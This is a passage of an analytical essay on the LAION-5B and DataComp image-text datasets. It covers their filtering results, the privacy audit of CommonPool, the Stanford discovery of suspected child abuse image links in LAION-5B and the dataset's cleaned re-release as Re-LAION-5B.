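| Best 30% by ViT-L/14 similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
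| Best 30%, and the image resembles ImageNet photos | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

The last row is DataComp-1B, the team's recommended dataset. They sorted image embeddings into 100,000 groups, kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training photos, and from those kept only the pairs with high similarity scores. With the same model and amount of training, OpenAI's data gives 75.5% on ImageNet. Within about a year of LAION-5B's release, a public dataset had clearly outperformed the private one that LAION set out to copy.

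Some of that lead comes from the filter's design, which selects pictures similar to those in ImageNet. But the average score across 38 tests also rose, and those tests include satellite images and tissue samples.

Cherti and colleagues guessed that LAION's filter favours retrieval. In the table, the filter ranks first on retrieval and third on ImageNet, so the guess looks right at this size. At each of the three smaller sizes, though, some other filter did better on retrieval.

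DataComp supports the idea of LAION-5B as a starting point, though the team collected new image-text pairs instead of cleaning up LAION-5B's. They reused its recipe, its downloading software and the training images for its pornography detector, and several LAION members joined the project. LAION-5B was useful to them as a prototype, but they could have learned much of its method from the code and paper alone.

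They also made different choices about safety:

| | LAION-5B | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Tagged, left in | Removed |
| Toxic captions | No check of the text | Removed |
| Faces | Left visible | Blurred by default on download |
| Permission from people pictured | Not sought | Not sought |
| Advice on use | Academic research only | Academic research only |

The LAION-5B team had left offensive pairs in to encourage research on how to clean datasets. Gadre and colleagues also wanted to encourage that research, but they removed about 19% of their downloaded pairs as unsafe and never published those links. They set the image filter to be strict, and it flagged 14.4% of images in a test sample, four times as many as Google's commercial detector. Blurring faces lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points in two small trials. LAION could probably have done much of this in 2022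 without spoiling the dataset for research.

Schmidt has since applied the same approach to text. He co-wrote *DataComp-LM*, or DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which sets up a contest using 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. He also co-wrote *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public set of 1.2 million questions with worked answers for training models to reason. Another AI model wrote those answers, so this project depends much less on collecting what people have put online.

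That fits what Schmidt says in public. "Eventually, we will run out of internet data to train on," he told Stanford University in November 2025. He blamed some of AI models' mistakes on deficiencies in their training data, and said that agents, which carry out complex tasks on their own, will probably need new specialised data. He argued there for better data, but didn't argue that it should be open.

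### Academic use only

Schuhmann and colleagues "strongly recommend" using LAION-5B only for academic research, and advise against putting models trained on it into products without careful study of their behaviour and biases. In the same paper, they present Stable Diffusion, which came from one of LAION's sponsors, as proof of what the data can do. It's hard to see the warning as a serious attempt to keep the data out of products when they cite one of its best-known uses as a success.

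The licence did not support it either, since the terms on LAION's metadata were permissive. Gadre and colleagues did the same with CommonPool. In their datasheet, they call it "incredibly irresponsible" to deploy software built on the pool, but they chose a licence that allows commercial use. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Some of those who posted questions on the project's code page said they were downloading the data for a company.

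Image generators can also reproduce pictures from their training data. Hong and colleagues cite research that recovered more than a thousand training images, nearly unchanged, from generators including Stable Diffusion. Repeated images make this more likely, and Birhane and colleagues cite a count of about 700 million duplicates in LAION-2B-en, nearly 30% of the dataset.

### The people in the pictures

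Neither team asked the people pictured for permission. Gadre and colleagues state that they notified nobody and did not conduct a formal ethics review. They relied on the LAION-5B team's reasoning that the images were public and the researchers weren't intervening in anyone's life. They also noted that ethics reviewers at NeurIPS had found no serious problem with LAION-5B.

Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool for personal information. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest version, a random 0.1% of the pool. They used software to read text in the images and flag names, numbers and addresses, then checked the flagged images by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

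The researchers searched the sample for résumés by keyword and found 3,634 images they could still download, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that didn't look fake. They matched 168 of these to a person online by at least three details, such as job title, university and graduation year. Since the sample was a thousandth of the pool, they estimated that the pool contained about 168,000 such documents, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the keywords were in English and people without a public profile couldn't be matched. Some of the résumés gave disabilities, criminal record checks or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

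They also tested the face blurring by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 images. It found real human faces in 854 images where DataComp's detector had found none. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is about 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of these faces were tiny, under 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognise. The blurring is also optional, and the published data includes the position of every detected face, which would help anyone who wanted to collect faces.

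In the press, Guo (2025) went a bit further than the audit, reporting in *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples* that the pool probably holds millions of images of passports, credit cards and other personal documents. Hong and colleagues give no total for identity documents, and they estimate that there are well under a million résumés.

The findings shouldn't have surprised DataComp's creators, who had already warned in their datasheet that sensitive data was "highly likely" and that the face detector could fail. The warning was honest, but it also means they released the pool expecting it to contain this kind of data.

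The dispute is about whether posting something online makes it fair to collect. Defenders say that LAION and DataComp published only links to pages anyone could visit, and that Common Crawl obeys websites' instructions to stay out. Hong and colleagues answer that someone who posts a résumé to find a job hasn't agreed to other uses of it. European data protection law covers personal data even when it is public, though California's makes exceptions for some public data. Many websites began refusing AI crawlers only in 2023, too late to affect snapshots that end in 2022.

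I find the objection about scale the most persuasive part of their case.

A document on an obscure page is hard to find, and an index of billions of links removes that protection. LAION offered a search tool so that people could find their own pictures and ask for their removal, but strangers could also use it to find those pictures.

People have to discover that they are in the dataset before they can ask for removal, and copies survive on other websites. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. A LAION author replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because LAION was "not hosting any of these images."

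LAION has done better in court on copyright. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its caption. A Hamburg court ruled in September 2024 that a German exception for scientific research covered the copy, and the city's higher regional court dismissed his appeal in December 2025.

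## Abusive content in LAION-5B: screening, discovery, withdrawal and re-release

Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal content while building LAION-5B, using CLIP embeddings to identify it. They left in pornographic, violent and racist images but published safety tags for them. They wanted to let users decide what to exclude and to encourage research on cleaning datasets.

### How the screening worked

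One program tagged pornographic and sexualised images, and a second, called Q16, tagged other inappropriate content such as violence. The team wanted every part of the project to be open source, so they built their own pornography detector instead of using a commercial one. They trained the first version on 682,000 images. On 5,000 hand-checked test images, it caught 96.45% of the sexual images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones.

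That detection rate doesn't apply to the tags in LAION-5B. The team later switched to a simpler detector that works from CLIP embeddings, for which they report no equivalent figure. They trained both detectors to recognise pornography in general, not child abuse.

Schuhmann and colleagues warn that the tags are imperfect and that nobody should rely on them to make a truly safe dataset. But in the appendix they write much more confidently that the tags suggest training an image generator on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images." They base this on how well the tags filtered results on LAION's search page, which is weak evidence about rare content among billions of images.

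The work passed the NeurIPS ethics review. The team also consulted the University of Washington, which said that the work didn't need to go before an ethics board because the data was public and the researchers weren't intervening with the people pictured. Those reasons concern the treatment of research subjects, so the university's answer isn't evidence that the links were legal. Schuhmann and colleagues don't mention anyone comparing the dataset with lists of known abuse images, the check that eventually exposed the problem.

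### The Stanford study

In September 2023, David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harms, started looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), he was following up a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a suspicious caption. Champandard also noticed that someone had reported a worrying entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. Seven months after that report, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. When Champandard complained publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, answered that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

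Anti-abuse researchers already knew that image generators could produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They assumed that the models were combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photos of children. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, asked whether real abuse images in the training data had also contributed.

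His main method was hash matching, which compares a file's short fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from known illegal files. He used Microsoft's PhotoDNA service and also ran software that looks for abuse images not yet on any list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that can legally view such material, checked the results where it could. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the researchers viewed no abuse content themselves. They reported their matches to C3P and to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

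Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Press reports differ mostly because some led with the first number and others with the second. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images, while *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) led with the confirmed cases. Both counts come from the study's first release. Thiel revised the study several times, most recently in April 2024, and LAION was still citing 1,008 that August.

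Material this rare is almost impossible to find by browsing. If p is the share of suspected instances in the dataset and n is the number of randomly chosen images that someone looks at, then

p = 3,226 ÷ 5.85 billion ≈ 0.55 per million

chance of meeting at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 5.4 million

That would take about nine weeks at one image per second, day and night. So Mitchell could be right that people had searched and found nothing, even though the dataset linked to thousands of suspected images.

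The count is also a minimum, because fingerprint lists are incomplete, the detection software misses some material, and about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he estimated the true number was 30 to 50% higher than what he could analyse, though his gut feeling was that it was two to five times higher.

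Thiel's evidence about the effect on image generators is much weaker than his evidence about the dataset. He wrote that the abuse images didn't necessarily change a model's output drastically, but that their presence "likely does still exert influence." He was also concerned that repeated copies of an image could make a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim's likeness. But he didn't test these effects directly by training one model with the images and another without them. His counts also cover all of LAION-5B, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers used only parts of it.

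### Thiel's criticism and LAION's reply

Thiel gave LAION some credit for trying to filter the data, but told 404 Media that the attempt was "not nearly enough." He told Hendrix that with help from a child-safety organisation, LAION could have removed every known abuse image during collection. Instead, its software compared images with a list of unwanted concepts, some of them badly chosen. "Underage", for instance, is a legal category, and image models aren't trained to recognise it.

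His claim about known images is a little too strong, since no list catches every altered copy. But LAION's machines were already downloading every picture to compare it with its caption, so they could have checked its fingerprint against the lists at the same time. Getting access to the lists would have been harder, so it mattered that nobody had consulted the organisations that keep them. *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023) quotes Thiel's impression that the builders were AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures.

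He also told O'Brien and Hadero that a dataset scraped from the whole web should have stayed inside a research operation, if anyone built it at all, and that LAION should not have made it public without much more rigorous checks.

LAION (2023) replied on 19 December, the day before the study came out. It said that its datasets contained only links to public web pages, that it had built and applied "rigorous filters" before release, and that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content." It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and reports abuse images, and it invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters. Schmidt has made no known public statement on the discovery.

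As LAION said, it distributed only links, but training a model on the images requires downloading them. Thiel wrote that anyone who had downloaded them, even in late 2023, would possess thousands of illegal images. 404 Media reports that in 2021 Richard Vencu, one of LAION's lead engineers, wrote in a public chat that they had tried to remove illegal images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

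In its announcement of the revised dataset, LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first, so that it can fix a flaw before the public hears about it. The complaint is fair, because LAION took the data down as soon as it heard and would probably have done so sooner if Stanford had warned it earlier.

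Thiel could do the study only because LAION had published its data, as he readily agreed when Hendrix raised the point. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted outsiders to be able to audit their training data too. This is consistent with his criticism of the release, because a dataset can be opened to auditors without being available for everyone to download, an option LAION had not offered.

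### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew both LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of any CSAM.

Cleaning the data took eight months. Between February and April 2024, LAION received lists of 2.2 million fingerprints from the IWF, 14 million from C3P and 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints taken of LAION-5B's images in March 2023 for a study of the risk that someone might swap harmful pictures into the dataset. Because these fingerprints already existed, LAION never had to open a suspicious link, and it could have run the same check nine months before Thiel's study appeared if it had had the lists.

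These are the matches that LAION reports:

| Source of fingerprints | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| C3P | 1,129 |
| IWF | 18 |
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Total, after removing overlaps | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, which it says include the 1,008 that outside experts had confirmed. It calls this number a "strict upper bound" on links to abuse material known to its partners, and says the total disproves claims that there were many thousands.

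LAION's own figures don't support that. C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 removed links matched only Thiel's list. If the two organisations' 16 million fingerprints missed that many suspected images, they could have missed others that Thiel didn't find either. LAION also used exact fingerprints, which don't match an image that has been changed even slightly, and no list covers images that nobody has reported yet. But LAION is right that many of the removed links were probably dead by then, and some may never have led to illegal material. The total therefore counts only the links LAION could identify and remove.

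Thiel had warned that removing only the illegal links would be dangerous, because the record of changes would amount to a list of them. LAION got round this by removing many millions of other pairs at the same time. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two versions:

- Re-LAION-5B research leaves out about 65 million of the original pairs, or 1.1%.
- Re-LAION-5B research-safe leaves out about 176 million, or 3%, including most of the pornography.

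LAION gives the new total as 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original. The removals it lists account for only part of the drop. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research before downloading it. LAION again chose a permissive licence while advising against commercial products. Thiel, who had said in December 2023 that the LAION datasets probably needed to be scrapped, commended the improvements.

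The revision also covered ordinary photos of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B after reviewing less than 0.0001% of it (fewer than 5,850 pairs). One entry revealed two young sisters' names and the hospital where the younger was born. The organisation reasonably calls its count a significant undercount, but the count can be scaled up to the whole dataset only if the reviewers chose their pairs at random.

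Human Rights Watch then also found photos of Australian children, and sent LAION 399 links in total. LAION said it could confirm private information in only some of them, but removed every link that matched. Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the removal and called for laws to protect all children's data, because its investigators had found these photos after checking only a tiny part of one dataset.

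### Old copies and trained models

Re-LAION-5B doesn't change the copies people had already downloaded. LAION published a way to clean them by deleting everything that isn't in the new version, but it can't make anyone do this. Research groups might be willing to, if they still know where their copies are.

Removing a picture from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, especially Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version with few safeguards. He thought there were probably thousands of models based on it, many adapted to make explicit images. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make fake sexual images of schoolchildren.

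Stability AI told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that Stability AI had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B. Runway's copy stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after Thiel's study. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway took it down on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

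Taking down Runway's page can't delete the copies of the model on people's computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of C3P had said of the model in December 2023.

Removing abuse images from the training data may not stop new models from generating such images either. If a model can combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children, it can produce fake abuse images without having been trained on real ones. The research version of Re-LAION-5B keeps about 111 million pairs that LAION cut from the research-safe version, mostly because they were likely to be pornographic. Developers of image generators therefore have good reason to use the research-safe version or filter the data themselves.

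### Other training datasets

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found the same problem in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected were abusive or harmful pictures of minors. That is about one in a thousand, compared with one in 1.8 million for the suspected images in LAION-5B. The higher rate isn't surprising, since some of NudeNet's pictures came from pornography sites. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a detector trained on it.

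Companies have also found suspected CSAM in private training data. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and most came from Amazon. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon had scanned data it gathered for training, including some from the public web, and says it removed the matches before using the data. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected material, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data.

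Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, which many people had assumed was behind the surge in reports. Amazon also says that it set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. So its hundreds of thousands of reports can't be compared with Thiel's 3,226 suspected instances, and outsiders can't do their own count because the data is private.

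Amazon's reports were also much less useful than Thiel's for getting images taken down. Thiel could give NCMEC and C3P the web addresses of the images he found, because LAION had published them. Amazon says it doesn't have the details of where its data came from, and NCMEC says it can't act on the reports without those details.
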